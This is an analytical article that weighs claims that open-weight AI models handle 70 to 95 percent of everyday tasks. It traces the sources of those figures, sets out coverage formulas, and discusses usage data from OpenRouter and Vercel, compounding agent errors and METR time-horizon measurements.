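# Are open-weight AI models good enough for most everyday tasks? How to assess claims of 95 percent coverage

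## What the claim says and who makes it

A large language model takes a prompt and produces text, code or some other output. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets during training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it, given the hardware. A closed model is available only through its developer's product or paid interface; the best known are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Keeping a model closed helps a company earn back what it spent on training, according to MIT Sloan. The frontier model is the most capable one available to the public at a given date, and in 2026 it has been a closed one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September closed models held the top four places on the Intelligence Index, a score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis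 builds from several benchmarks, and open-weight models held the next four.

Many developers, executives and researchers think this ranking matters little for ordinary use. They say open-weight models already do most of what people want from AI, and they put the share at anywhere from 70 to 95 percent. If they are right, many people and companies are paying for capability they do not need, since open-weight models usually cost far less to run and the best trail the frontier by only a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026. But the percentages do not all measure the same thing, and the people who quote them seldom explain what they counted.

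Many of these people also say "open source" when they mean open-weight. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, also asks developers to disclose how they assembled their training data, and Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases did so. Licences vary too. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, reports that Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under one that restricts commercial use. These differences don't affect how well a model does a task, but they may determine whether a company can use it.

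### From the data centre to the laptop

*Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) puts the size of open-weight models at anywhere from under 1 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is near the top, with 2.8 trillion. Even at four bits per parameter, its weights alone would fill about 1.4 terabytes, more than ten times the memory of a very well-equipped laptop, and RedMonk calls the model impractical to run locally. IBM's Granite models, which have 30 billion parameters or fewer, suit a company that wants a model on its own premises for one kind of job.

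People can use Kimi K3 without a data centre, though, because many companies host open-weight models on their own servers and offer access to them. Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, assures readers that they need neither an expensive computer nor any expertise. "Using an open-weight model" can therefore mean running one on a laptop or sending every prompt to a company's servers.

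The available hardware limits how good a model someone can run. In September 2026 Mozilla compared the best index score available at each level of hardware. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computation, scored 23 points below. Index points are not percentages of tasks, so this doesn't mean the single-GPU model fails at 23 percent more tasks. But a claim that is true of the best open-weight model in a data centre could be false of the best one that runs on a desktop computer.

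To fit a big model into a laptop's memory, people compress it by storing each parameter in fewer bits, a method called quantization that can reduce accuracy. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, lists what would fit on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory in May 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scores 47 on the Intelligence Index at full precision, but the laptop can only hold a compressed version, which takes up 80.8 gigabytes. Qwen3.6 27B scores a point lower and takes up 15 gigabytes at about four bits per parameter. Someone who runs either compressed model at home may get results as good as its score suggests, or somewhat worse.

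### The figures and the people behind them

Most of the quotable figures come from people who run companies. The AI Corner reported a forecast by Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Matan Grinberg, who heads the software company Factory, gave an interview to an investor's podcast, and his figure appears on the episode page, 20VC's *Matan Grinberg* (2026). Jeffrey Morgan runs Ollama, whose software lets people run open-weight models on their own machines. The episode notes of GTMnow, a podcast on how technology companies sell, include his forecast and a target that the telephone company AT&T has set itself. The 95 percent figure appears in a newsletter issue, *The Intelligence Gap Is Dead*, and a consultancy's blog post gives a figure of 78 percent, which it attributes to Stanford.

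| Figure | Who | What the figure counts | Measurement or forecast | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | *The Intelligence Gap Is Dead* | Open models' performance as a share of the frontier's, March 2026 | Looks like a measurement; no source | Unknown |
| 90 percent | Jeffrey Morgan of Ollama, on GTMnow | Everyday AI tasks that will run locally | Forecast, within a year | Ollama offers software and a cloud service for open models |
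| 80 to 90 percent | Matan Grinberg of Factory, on 20VC | Frontier-model work that open source can replace | Assertion about the present | Factory sells a coding agent that works with any model |
| 80 percent | Brian Armstrong of Coinbase, in The AI Corner | Workloads on models 99 percent cheaper than today's frontier | Forecast, 12 to 18 months | Coinbase buys AI and wants to pay less for it |
| 78 percent | A consultancy, crediting Stanford | Companies' calls to models where the user could not tell the difference | Looks like a measurement; no traceable study | The consultancy builds AI systems that can use open models |
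| 70 percent | AT&T, in the notes of GTMnow | AT&T's own AI usage on open models, 40 percent so far | Target | AT&T buys AI |

Armstrong's forecast, as The AI Corner reports it, specifies a price but not a licence, so cheap closed models could fulfil part of it. He evidently has open-weight models in mind, since he also describes them as three to six months behind the frontier and 99 percent cheaper to run. Coinbase uses a router, software that sends each request to one of several models. According to The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models*, the router chooses by task, price and how much earlier computation it can reuse. Armstrong advises continuing to send complex queries to frontier models. The 80 percent is therefore the share of work that a company expects to send to cheaper models. A manager could reach that share by changing a setting, so it doesn't measure how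 good the answers are.

Grinberg's figure is the only one from an executive about what open-weight models can already do. It appears in a list of the episode's topics, with no method given. Factory builds agents that carry out long software jobs with little human input, so he probably has software work in mind, which is quite different from everyday use. He also has a stake in the claim, because Factory's selling point is that customers can swap one model for another. In another podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Factory’s Matan Grinberg*, he argues that open-weight models will capture most tokens by staying one generation behind the frontier at a fraction of the cost. (Companies bill for AI by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one.) Both podcasts belong to investors in Factory. He could still be right, since a company that runs many models side by side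 probably sees more of their failures than most people do, and it could publish a count of them.

Morgan's 90 percent is a forecast about where tasks will run. For it to come true, models small enough for local machines have to be good enough for nearly all everyday tasks, and people who now open a chatbot in a browser have to switch to them, or the makers of their phones and laptops have to make the switch for them. The forecast could fail even if the models are good enough, because people may keep their current habits. Morgan's published evidence is about companies and comes from Ollama's own clients. *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models* (Morgan, 2026) describes a financial technology firm that sent most of its engineering work to open models, kept frontier models for complex problems, and after two weeks saw a 30 percent saving on token costs. The article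 also says that DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about a thirteenth as much as Anthropic's Opus 5. If the firm got anything like that discount, the work it moved had accounted for only about a third of its bill, even though it was most of the engineering work.

### Tracing the 95 and the 78 percent

A search found no study in which open-weight models did 95 percent of everyday tasks. It did find a chart in *The Intelligence Gap Is Dead* with a line that climbs from 62 percent of "proprietary frontier performance" in June 2024 to 95 percent in March 2026. The chart has no source, and it is hard to reconcile with an infographic further down the same issue that starts from 80 percent in 2024. The last paragraph concludes that closed models no longer justify their price for 90 percent of use cases, but a share of use cases is a different quantity from relative performance, and the issue doesn't explain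 how one leads to the other.

It is hard to infer the share of everyday tasks an open-weight model can handle from the ratio of its test score to a frontier model's. Suppose a frontier model answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly and an open-weight model answers 57. The open-weight model has 95 percent of the frontier model's score, but it still gets 43 questions wrong. Test designers pick hard questions on purpose, because easy ones do not reveal differences between models. On everyday requests, both models might succeed nearly every time, and the open-weight model would then handle well over 95 percent of tasks. The share would be lower if its extra failures fell on things that people do every day.

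The ratio also depends heavily on the choice of test. The investor Tunguz, in *Model Release Exhaustion*, put the best open-weight model at 80 percent of the frontier score by May 2026, two months after the newsletter's figure of 95 percent. In July Mozilla announced that the performance gap had narrowed to 3 percent. It is much more likely that the three sources measured different things than that open-weight models fell from 95 to 80 percent of the frontier and then rose to 97 within about four months.

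The number 95 also comes up in the same conversations with other meanings. According to the GTMnow notes on Morgan's interview, closed models take 95 percent of revenue, and 95 percent of enterprise AI spending goes to work that has not reached production. Neither figure measures what open-weight models can do. A listener could remember "open models" and "95 percent" and connect them, though there is no evidence that the claim began this way.

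The consultancy attributes the 78 percent figure to a recent analysis by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. According to the post, the analysis found that in roughly 78 percent of companies' calls to language models, the end user could not tell a competent open model from a frontier one. But the post gives no title, author or date for the analysis, so readers cannot check which companies' calls it covered or whether anybody asked the end users. Unless the analysis appears, the consultancy's claim is the only evidence for the figure. It may be a misremembered version of the 71.3 percent coverage that Stanford researchers published for models that run on local hardware, but this is a guess.

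### Coverage as a formula

It helps to write down what a share of tasks is. Take a set of tasks numbered from 1 to n. Give each task *i* a weight wᵢ, so that the weights add up to one. Let sᵢ be 1 if the model's result on that task meets the standard, and 0 if it does not. Then:

**coverage = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ**

If every task weighs the same, this is just the fraction of tasks that the model does to the standard. To get a number out of the formula, someone has to settle four things:

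- which tasks are in the set
- how much each task weighs
- what standard a result has to meet
- which exact model does the work, and how it runs, including any compression and the software around it

A model's coverage depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose an office worker sends an AI nine short emails and one long coding job in a day, and an open-weight model can handle the emails but not the coding. Coverage is 90 percent by requests, but if the coding job used 80 percent of the day's tokens, coverage by tokens is only 20 percent. Measures of real traffic can diverge about as widely. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* that open-weight models accounted for 56 percent of tokens and 14 percent of estimated spending in August 2026 on a gateway run by the company Vercel, which passes developers' requests to many different models.

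Those two percentages are at least measurements, and they reflect a steep rise from the previous December, when the token share was 7 percent, according to Gillin. But they measure use. A developer may choose a cheap model and tolerate its failures, or keep paying for a frontier model out of habit when a cheap one would do. Gateway traffic data don't distinguish between these cases, so usage share could be higher or lower than coverage.

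None of the six figures in the table comes with all four items. Morgan and Armstrong each name a rough set of tasks (everyday AI tasks, a company's workloads) but no standard. Grinberg's figure implies a standard, since one model can hardly replace another without doing the job about as well. The 78 percent figure has the clearest standard, that the user cannot tell the difference, but its study is missing. Only AT&T's target has an obvious set of tasks and an owner who could check it, but AT&T is counting usage.

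### Absolute and relative coverage

The standard for coverage can be absolute or relative. A task counts as done under absolute coverage when the result meets the user's need, and under relative coverage when the result is no worse than a frontier model's.

Suppose the frontier model succeeds on 97 of 100 equally weighted tasks and the open-weight model succeeds on 92. Because 92 is about 95 percent of 97, someone could truthfully report that the open-weight model has 95 percent of the frontier model's success rate. But a user who switches from the frontier model goes from three failures to eight, more than two and a half times as many, and may notice the switch much more than "95 percent" suggests.

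Even this ratio is only a proxy for relative coverage, which is measured task by task. If the open-weight model also fails the three tasks that the frontier model fails, it is no worse on those three and on the 92 it gets right, for a total of 95. If it solves those three, all eight of its failures are on tasks that the frontier model gets right, so it is no worse on only 92. The two success rates are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires comparing the two models' results on each task.

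The two kinds of coverage can differ much more than this. On very hard work, a frontier model might succeed at 20 tasks in a hundred and an open-weight model at 19. Relative coverage is again 95 percent, but the open-weight model fails at 81 of the tasks. On easy work, absolute coverage tends to be the higher of the two. If both models draft a note to a landlord, either draft will probably do, so absolute coverage is complete. But a careful reader might prefer the frontier model's draft most of the time, and relative coverage would then be low.

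People in the industry often make the relative claim without giving the absolute numbers. Dheeraj Pandey, chief executive of the business-software company DevRev, told Gillin that on a benchmark DevRev created, open-weight and frontier models get "almost the same accuracy and precision on enterprise tasks". That may well be right, but it leaves out how accurate either of them is, which a company would want to know before letting one answer its customers.

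RedMonk instead defines "good enough" as the level that the best closed models reached in November 2025, when in its view they became massively more useful than their predecessors. It judges that open-weight models reached that level in April or in the summer of 2026, depending on the definition. The advantage of a fixed threshold is that new closed models don't change the result. Coverage relative to the current frontier can drop overnight because somebody releases a better closed model, but a person whose open-weight model already did everything they needed loses nothing unless the release changes what they want to do.

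## The case that open-weight models are good enough for most tasks

On many everyday tasks, a more capable model has nothing left to improve once a letter of complaint makes its point or the transcript of a phone call has every word right. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View and uses both frontier models and cheaper ones, says in Fast Company Middle East's *The era of ‘good enough’ AI has arrived*, "You don't need Nobel scientist intelligence to appeal a parking ticket." He compares the extra capability to an 8K television whose picture the buyer can hardly tell from 4K.

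If everyday tasks require only so much capability, the gap between open-weight models and the frontier should matter less over time. In *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, Lorica (2026) estimates that gap at about four months and argues that the frontier's lead matters less when a cheaper model can already do the job. Lorica, who writes about data and AI and admits a bias toward open source, expects AI to follow the same path as operating systems, where the free Linux displaced the commercial Solaris.

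### A fixed lag and a shrinking gap

The reasoning is easier to check with symbols. Suppose every task has a difficulty d, and a model can do the task when its capability is at least d. Write F(t) for the frontier model's capability at time t. If open-weight models reach each level after a lag L, the best of them has capability F(t − L), and the tasks that still require a frontier model are the ones in between:

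**F(t − L) < d ≤ F(t)**

Both ends of this range rise over time, so if few everyday tasks are very hard, fewer and fewer of them fall inside it. Suppose the frontier model can do 80 of 100 everyday tasks at first, then 90, 95 and 98 at six-month intervals, and open-weight models are always six months behind. The frontier model's advantage shrinks from ten tasks to five and then to three, even though the lag never changes.

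Vinay Kuruvila, chief technology officer of the dating app Tinder, has offered an estimate of how much work lies below the current frontier. He thinks that models such as OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable are capable enough for about 90 percent of Tinder's tasks, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. Open-weight models would then cover about 90 percent too once they get to where those models are now, provided the tasks stay the same. (His figure is about closed models, though somebody could easily repeat it as a figure about open ones.)

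Azhar predicts that people's tasks will change, because cheap AI will give them new habits that "eventually generate demand for capabilities that only the frontier can satisfy". Someone who is used to having AI write the parking appeal may next want it to collect the evidence, file the appeal and deal with the replies. A shift of this kind is already visible on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that agents sent 19 percent of its tokens in December 2025 and 79 percent in November 2026. But open-weight models took over most of the platform's traffic in the same months, so much of the new work evidently did not need frontier models.

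The formula also leaves out reliability. A model may write a perfect appeal on one attempt and a useless one on the next. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Fast Company Middle East that running a cheap model six times to get one right answer may cost next to nothing, but that almost every user would rather pay $20 a month to nearly guarantee a correct response the first time. The ceiling argument therefore works only if open-weight models reach the ceiling nearly every time.

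The argument also applies to closed models. In *Small, local AI models are probably all we need*, the blogger lance guesses that in most applications a business earns no extra revenue by using a frontier model instead of the best alternative. But lance thinks the model most likely to survive is Google's Gemini Flash Lite, which is cheap, fast and closed. If everyday tasks require only limited capability, a cheap model can be good enough whether it is open or closed. The case for open weights in particular depends on other advantages, namely that several companies can host the same model and compete on price, and that no developer can withdraw it.

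### Good enough for code and for a university

In *Open-weights AI models have become good enough*, the software developer Senko Rašić argues that these models can now handle serious software engineering, which is much harder than a parking appeal. He reached this conclusion after spending a week in July 2026 with Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, and he thinks closed models reached the same level in October or November 2025. He had K3, Qwen and Anthropic's Fable build a web app from the same specification. The results were very similar, and an AI judge (a model that grades the work of other models) approved all three, with Fable slightly ahead. Rašić does not accept the benchmarks that put the open models level with the frontier, but he values open models as insurance in case closed ones become too expensive or their developers restrict them.

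One web app is a small test. And a model that is good enough for engineering may not be good enough for easier work, because its abilities can be uneven. Mozilla reports that K3 came first on a test of front-end coding but clearly trailed Fable 5 on a test of professional knowledge work.

The CUNY AI Lab, at the City University of New York, runs nearly all its applications on open-weight models. The university has about 225,000 degree-seeking students, and the lab works on a fixed budget. In July 2026 the lab found that the open-weight models it uses cost between $0.87 and $4.40 per million tokens of output, while the leading closed models cost between $12 and $30. It also found that its best open-weight model scored 91.2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the best closed model scored 94.3. On SWE-bench Pro, which asks for working fixes to real software, the scores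 were 62.1 and 69.2.

Neither test resembles most of what students and staff want from AI, and the lab admits that no benchmark yet measures whether open-weight models are as useful as closed ones across a university's work. The lab's own applications are better evidence, but it does not report how often they give bad answers or whether users would notice a change of model. One group of these applications, the Studios, still runs on Claude, which the lab says is only until it finalises procurement.

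### Nagle and Yue on price, performance and use

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech tried to estimate how much money buyers could save. They used price data from OpenRouter, which handled just under 1 percent of the market for running language models, and tracked daily token use there from May to September 2025. They then matched each model with its scores from Artificial Analysis and from LM Arena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer.

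Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* that open models averaged 89.6 percent of closed models' performance and usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks, compared with 27 a year earlier. Open models cost 23 cents per million tokens on average, compared with $1.86 for closed models. Closed models still processed almost 80 percent of the tokens and took nearly 96 percent of the revenue.

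Nagle and Yue calculated that if OpenRouter's users replaced their closed models with better-scoring open ones wherever they could, they would spend over 70 percent less and get benchmark performance over 14 percent higher. In a market of about $35 billion, this could save about $25 billion a year, the study's best-known figure. That figure leaves out the cost of switching, which Eastwood says Nagle considers a valid reason to hesitate, since companies build a lot around the model they have.

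The calculation assumes that benchmark scores capture what buyers care about. If closed models are better in some way the benchmarks miss, buyers who switch would lose that advantage. Economists from MIT, Boston University and Microsoft leaned toward this explanation for a similar pattern. They found that open models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones of equal measured intelligence but had less than 30 percent of tokens, as quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Nagle puts more weight on misconceptions, such as the belief that using an open model makes private data public. The usage data fit either explanation. In the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle says closed models dominate, "but not necessarily because they're better". He is also chief economist of the foundation, which supports open-source software.

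### Adoption in 2026

Usage has since turned around, which is the main evidence for the view that open-weight models are good enough. On OpenRouter, their share of tokens rose from 31 percent to 78 percent in a year. Vercel publishes monthly figures for its gateway; *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers the spring, and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* covers July. Vaughan-Nichols reported an open-weight share of 56 percent for August, but heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported in October that the share had passed 70 percent for the first time.

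| Platform | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, from Nagle and Yue | May to September 2025 | About 20 percent | About 4 percent |
| OpenRouter | Week of 1 December 2025 | 31 percent | No figure |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11 percent | Under 4 percent |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29 percent | Under 4 percent |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36 percent | Nearly 9 percent |
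| Vercel | August 2026 | 56 percent | 14 percent |
| Vercel, from heise online | Reported 19 October 2026 | Over 70 percent | No figure |
| OpenRouter | Week of 23 November 2026 | 78 percent | Just over a quarter |

DeepSeek accounts for much of the early rise at Vercel. Its models processed 22.6 percent of the gateway's tokens in June, when all open-weight models together processed 29 percent. In July the change was concentrated in consumer products. DeepSeek's share of tokens from personal assistants more than tripled in a month, while Google's fell by more than half. Personal assistant traffic is the closest to everyday use, so this shift supports the claim better than the total does. But the assistants' developers chose the model, and users may not know that it changed.

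Many buyers also settle for much less than 95 percent of the frontier's score. Tunguz (2026, *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*) looked at the most-used models on OpenRouter between November 2025 and May 2026. About 84 percent of their tokens went to models that scored more than 10 percent below the week's best. In one week of August, the six models that accounted for 80 percent of the volume averaged 77 percent of the frontier score, at a fortieth of Fable 5's price. If these buyers are choosing sensibly, a fairly large gap in test scores makes little difference to much of their work.

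AT&T is the most detailed case of a single company. Tan (2026) reports in *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* that Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data and AI officer, told the New York Times that open models made up 20 percent of the company's AI use by May and 40 percent by September, and might reach 60 percent in the coming months. Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* reports that open models do all of AT&T's summarising of customer service calls, and that a model the company customised with telecom data helps agents find the cause of network faults.

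Markus also told the Times that AT&T was saving up to 80 percent on AI costs compared with earlier in the year. Switching models could hardly have cut the whole bill by that much. Even if AT&T had started the year with no open models, moving 40 percent of its work to models that cost 90 percent less would cut the bill by only 36 percent, assuming that work was average in price. The moved work could have been unusually expensive, or AT&T could have saved in other ways. More likely, the figure describes only the work that moved. A few weeks earlier, Dow Jones quoted him as saying that AT&T had saved 80 to 90 percent "in certain applications".

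### What developers say about performance

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData asked 1,411 developers about the challenges of using open models, and 17 percent said performance was not good enough. That tied for last among the ten problems listed, well behind computing costs at 27 percent and security, privacy or compliance at 26 percent. Half of the developers used both open and closed models, 29 percent used only open ones and 21 percent used only closed ones.

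The 17 percent figure counts developers, not tasks, so it doesn't imply that open-weight models cover 83 percent of tasks. A developer who ticked the box may have had trouble with one task in a hundred or with most of them, and someone who did not tick it may never have tried anything hard. Another 18 percent said they had difficulty evaluating or comparing models, and some of them presumably don't know whether performance is good enough. Still, if open-weight models regularly failed at what developers built with them, more than 17 percent would probably have complained.

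The same survey found that open models reached production 12 points less often than closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, blames inadequate tools. It notes that larger companies get closed models into production more reliably but do no better with open ones, and that developers who gave up on open models cited operational problems. This explanation is plausible, but there are others. People experiment more freely with models that are free to download, so part of the gap may be experiments that nobody meant to finish. Developers may also have dropped some products because the models' answers were poor. Whatever the cause, a company that lacks the tools to run an open-weight model can't benefit from its quality.

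### From use to adequacy

A high share of traffic is evidence that open models are good enough only if the users behind it resemble the people the claim is about. OpenRouter lets developers swap one model for another, and Nagle himself said it attracts users more willing than most to try open models. Its figures also leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, as Tunguz notes, and most ordinary users of those products never choose between companies' models. In August 2026, when open models already had most of Vercel's tokens, the research firm Gartner put them at less than 10 percent of business use cases, according to Dow Jones. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found them "far from the norm" in large companies that month. Scott Likens, the global chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, said open models were one of clients'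 main topics of conversation but that he didn't see them used at scale.

Tokens are a poor unit for everyday tasks, too. A model that writes at length or needs several attempts gets a larger share of tokens without getting more done, and Weinbach's user who runs a cheap model six times adds all six attempts to the total. Agents distort the count even more, because they send earlier instructions and files back to the model at every step. OpenRouter found that the average agent request in October carried about 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from a person. In November, agents sent 79 percent of tokens but made only 21 percent of requests. People typing questions surely used some open-weight models, since DeepSeek overtook Google in August as the company with the most text requests on OpenRouter, according to Mozilla. But the 78 percent of tokens that open-weight models had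 in late November doesn't show how much people used them, because it is arithmetically possible that nearly all of those tokens came from agents.

Rising AI bills also push companies to switch. 机器之心 reports that in January Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI over the year, but by July it was spending at an annual rate of $10 million. Kuruvila said he did not want to see another tenfold rise, and Tinder has started to send some of its users' requests to open-weight models. A firm facing such bills might well accept somewhat poorer answers.

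It is harder to say how much of the overall shift is due to price. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. This is weak evidence that buyers ignore price, because better models tend to cost more, so the effects of quality and price could cancel out. The size of the discount is more informative. Open models were about 87 percent cheaper per token in Nagle and Yue's data from mid-2025, when they had a fifth of the tokens. OpenRouter's figures for November 2026 imply nearly the same discount, yet open-weight models now have more than three-quarters of the tokens, so something besides the discount must have changed. Improvement in the open models is an obvious candidate, and OpenRouter itself credits their better performance as agents. Growing AI bills are another, since an 87 percent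 discount is worth far more to a company that spends ten times as much.

Companies also tend to move their easiest work first. Jerry Tang, whose company Atlas Cloud sells access to AI models, told Tan that open models often excel at simple, specialised tasks and that closed ones remain best for heavy-duty work such as coding. AT&T's call summaries suit open models because the work is high-volume and much the same every day. If the first 40 percent went smoothly because it was easy, that is weak evidence that the next 40 percent will too. AT&T also tuned its models on its own data, so someone who uses an open-weight model without tuning it may not get the same results.

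Supporters can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that customers who keep a cheaper model in production have judged it on their own work, which no benchmark measures, and have a reason to switch back if it fails. At least some companies do check. Markus told the Financial Times that AT&T moves a task if accuracy does not clearly fall. Kulp said the software company SmartBear is running its own experiment to find out where open-weight models make sense before it routes any prompts to them. Contracts, procurement rules and habit also keep companies using closed models for some work that open ones could do.

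The reply is strongest where failures are easy to see and harm the company that chose the model. If an open model breaks a software build, a developer finds out within minutes. If it leaves an important detail out of a call summary, the customer may have to call again, and AT&T may never connect the second call with the summary. Customers who switched recently have also had little chance to discover the rarer failures. Nearly half of the tokens that OpenRouter processed in the year to November came in the last eight full weeks, so much of the traffic behind the 78 percent is recent.

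The reply also supports a narrower claim than people usually make. If AT&T is happy with open models for 40 percent of its AI use, they are probably good enough for that 40 percent, at that price. To estimate coverage, AT&T would also have to test them on the remaining 60 percent. It has over a thousand internal uses for AI, so it could count how many an open-weight model handles acceptably, including those it has not yet tried to move.

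## The case that the frontier lead still matters in ordinary work

People who doubt that open-weight models are good enough for most everyday tasks expect that the work companies have not yet moved to them will be much harder to move. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who wants to build open models, gave reasons for this in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, some months before Kimi K3 appeared. He wrote that open models had always been 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones and that the gap was more likely to grow than shrink. He also wrote that many of the most impressive gains in closed models "feel totally unmeasured on public benchmarks".

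Lambert's explanation begins with distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Developers of open models could once copy a lot this way because the closed model's whole answer was visible. For coding agents, the prompts and practice environments used in training matter most, and companies can easily hide those. Lambert also expects closed developers to pull ahead in fields such as law and healthcare, where much of the useful training material is not on the public web. And a closed developer can design the model, its tools and its interface to fit together, while an open-weight model has to work in everybody else's software.

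This is hard to check. If public benchmarks miss the improvements, a small gap on them, like Raschka's 93 days, isn't evidence against Lambert's view, but the benchmarks can't support it either. He relies on his own experience with closed coding agents and on conversations with businesses, which told him that closed models are still better at most things. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly judged that K3 does better on benchmarks than it probably will in practice. But after K3 came out, Lambert warned on Interconnects that many people who shape the discussion have an incentive to play down the best open models. He also accepts that open models work remarkably well for countless uses, including some valuable coding.

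Max Weinbach told Fast Company Middle East that models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 are solid for light use but tend to break down on vibe coding, where the user describes a program and leaves the code to the AI. He said agent software doesn't fix this because "the model just isn't capable". The versions he named have about 30 billion parameters, so his remark applies to models for a laptop, not to Kimi K3, which is about ninety times as large.

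Users who report failures often have the same kind of model in mind. In the Hacker News thread *What was the last task where only a frontier model could do it?*, one developer described having Fable and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 audit the same code for bugs. Qwen found several problems, but Fable found many more, including serious ones that involved multiple services. The developer thinks frontier models are overkill for following detailed instructions. Most of the other replies compare a new closed model with an older closed one, so they are evidence that capability matters, but not that the best open-weight models lack it.

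### Small differences over many steps

An agent that fixes a program or plans a trip works through many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, and all n steps have to succeed, then:

**chance of finishing the job = pⁿ**

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time succeeds at a 50-step job about 61 percent of the time, compared with about 36 percent for a model that is right 98 percent of the time. Someone who only asks single questions would hardly notice the difference between these models, but it would be clear within a day to someone who gives them long jobs.

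The formula assumes that the steps are independent, so an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. It also assumes that any error ruins the job, which is often untrue. A coding agent can run its program, see it crash and try something else. Suppose both models catch and fix nine in ten of their errors. Their remaining error rates are then 0.1 and 0.2 percent per step, and they finish 95 and 90 percent of the jobs. The gap shrinks from 24 points to about 5. But the weaker model may also be worse at catching errors. If it fixes only seven in ten, it finishes 74 percent of the jobs, and the gap is about 21 points.

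Moonshot's testing suggests that open-weight agents recover from many errors. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* describes a coding session in which K2.6 made over 4,000 tool calls in 12 hours. An agent that couldn't recover from errors would have less than a 2 percent chance of completing 4,000 calls, even if each call had a 99.9 percent chance of success. Moonshot chose which run to publish, so this one doesn't show how often K2.6 gets this far.

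Errors at different steps aren't independent, either. The evaluation nonprofit METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the outcome evidently depends on whether the model can do a particular job at all, rather than on an unlucky error at one step.

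This also limits what users can gain by running a cheap model again. louismegatron argues in a post using METR's data that Chinese open models can match the frontier by making two attempts, and still cost less. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds half the time would have a 75 percent chance of at least one success in two tries. But if results split into thirds as GPT-5's did, with even odds on the mixed third, a second try raises success only from 50 to 58 percent. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt.

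Compounding errors hardly matter for a single question or a short draft, and become a problem for everyday use only as people start to hand over entire multi-step tasks.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a task can get before a model starts to fail. It pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Then it runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for the task, and agents usually finish much faster.

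The time horizons of closed models, meaning the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long those tasks take a person, have grown very quickly. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

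Few open-weight models have time-horizon estimates. The latest open-weight model in the update log on METR's time-horizon page is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, with a horizon of just under an hour. Opus 4.5 came out the same month and has a horizon about five times as long.

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and got a much smaller difference. It estimated that open models lag by about 4.4 months, which would let closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Using a figure of twelve hours for Opus 4.6, Mozilla concluded that "either model does the job" on tasks under eight hours and that neither does on tasks over twelve.

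The second half of that reading is out of date, now that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours. The first half was never quite right, because a model succeeds only half the time on tasks as long as its horizon. Dividing the closed model's twelve-hour horizon by 1.74 gives about seven hours for Mozilla's open-weight model, which would therefore fail slightly more often than it succeeded on an eight-hour task. The closed model would fail perhaps four times in ten, and few people would consider either one reliable enough for the job.

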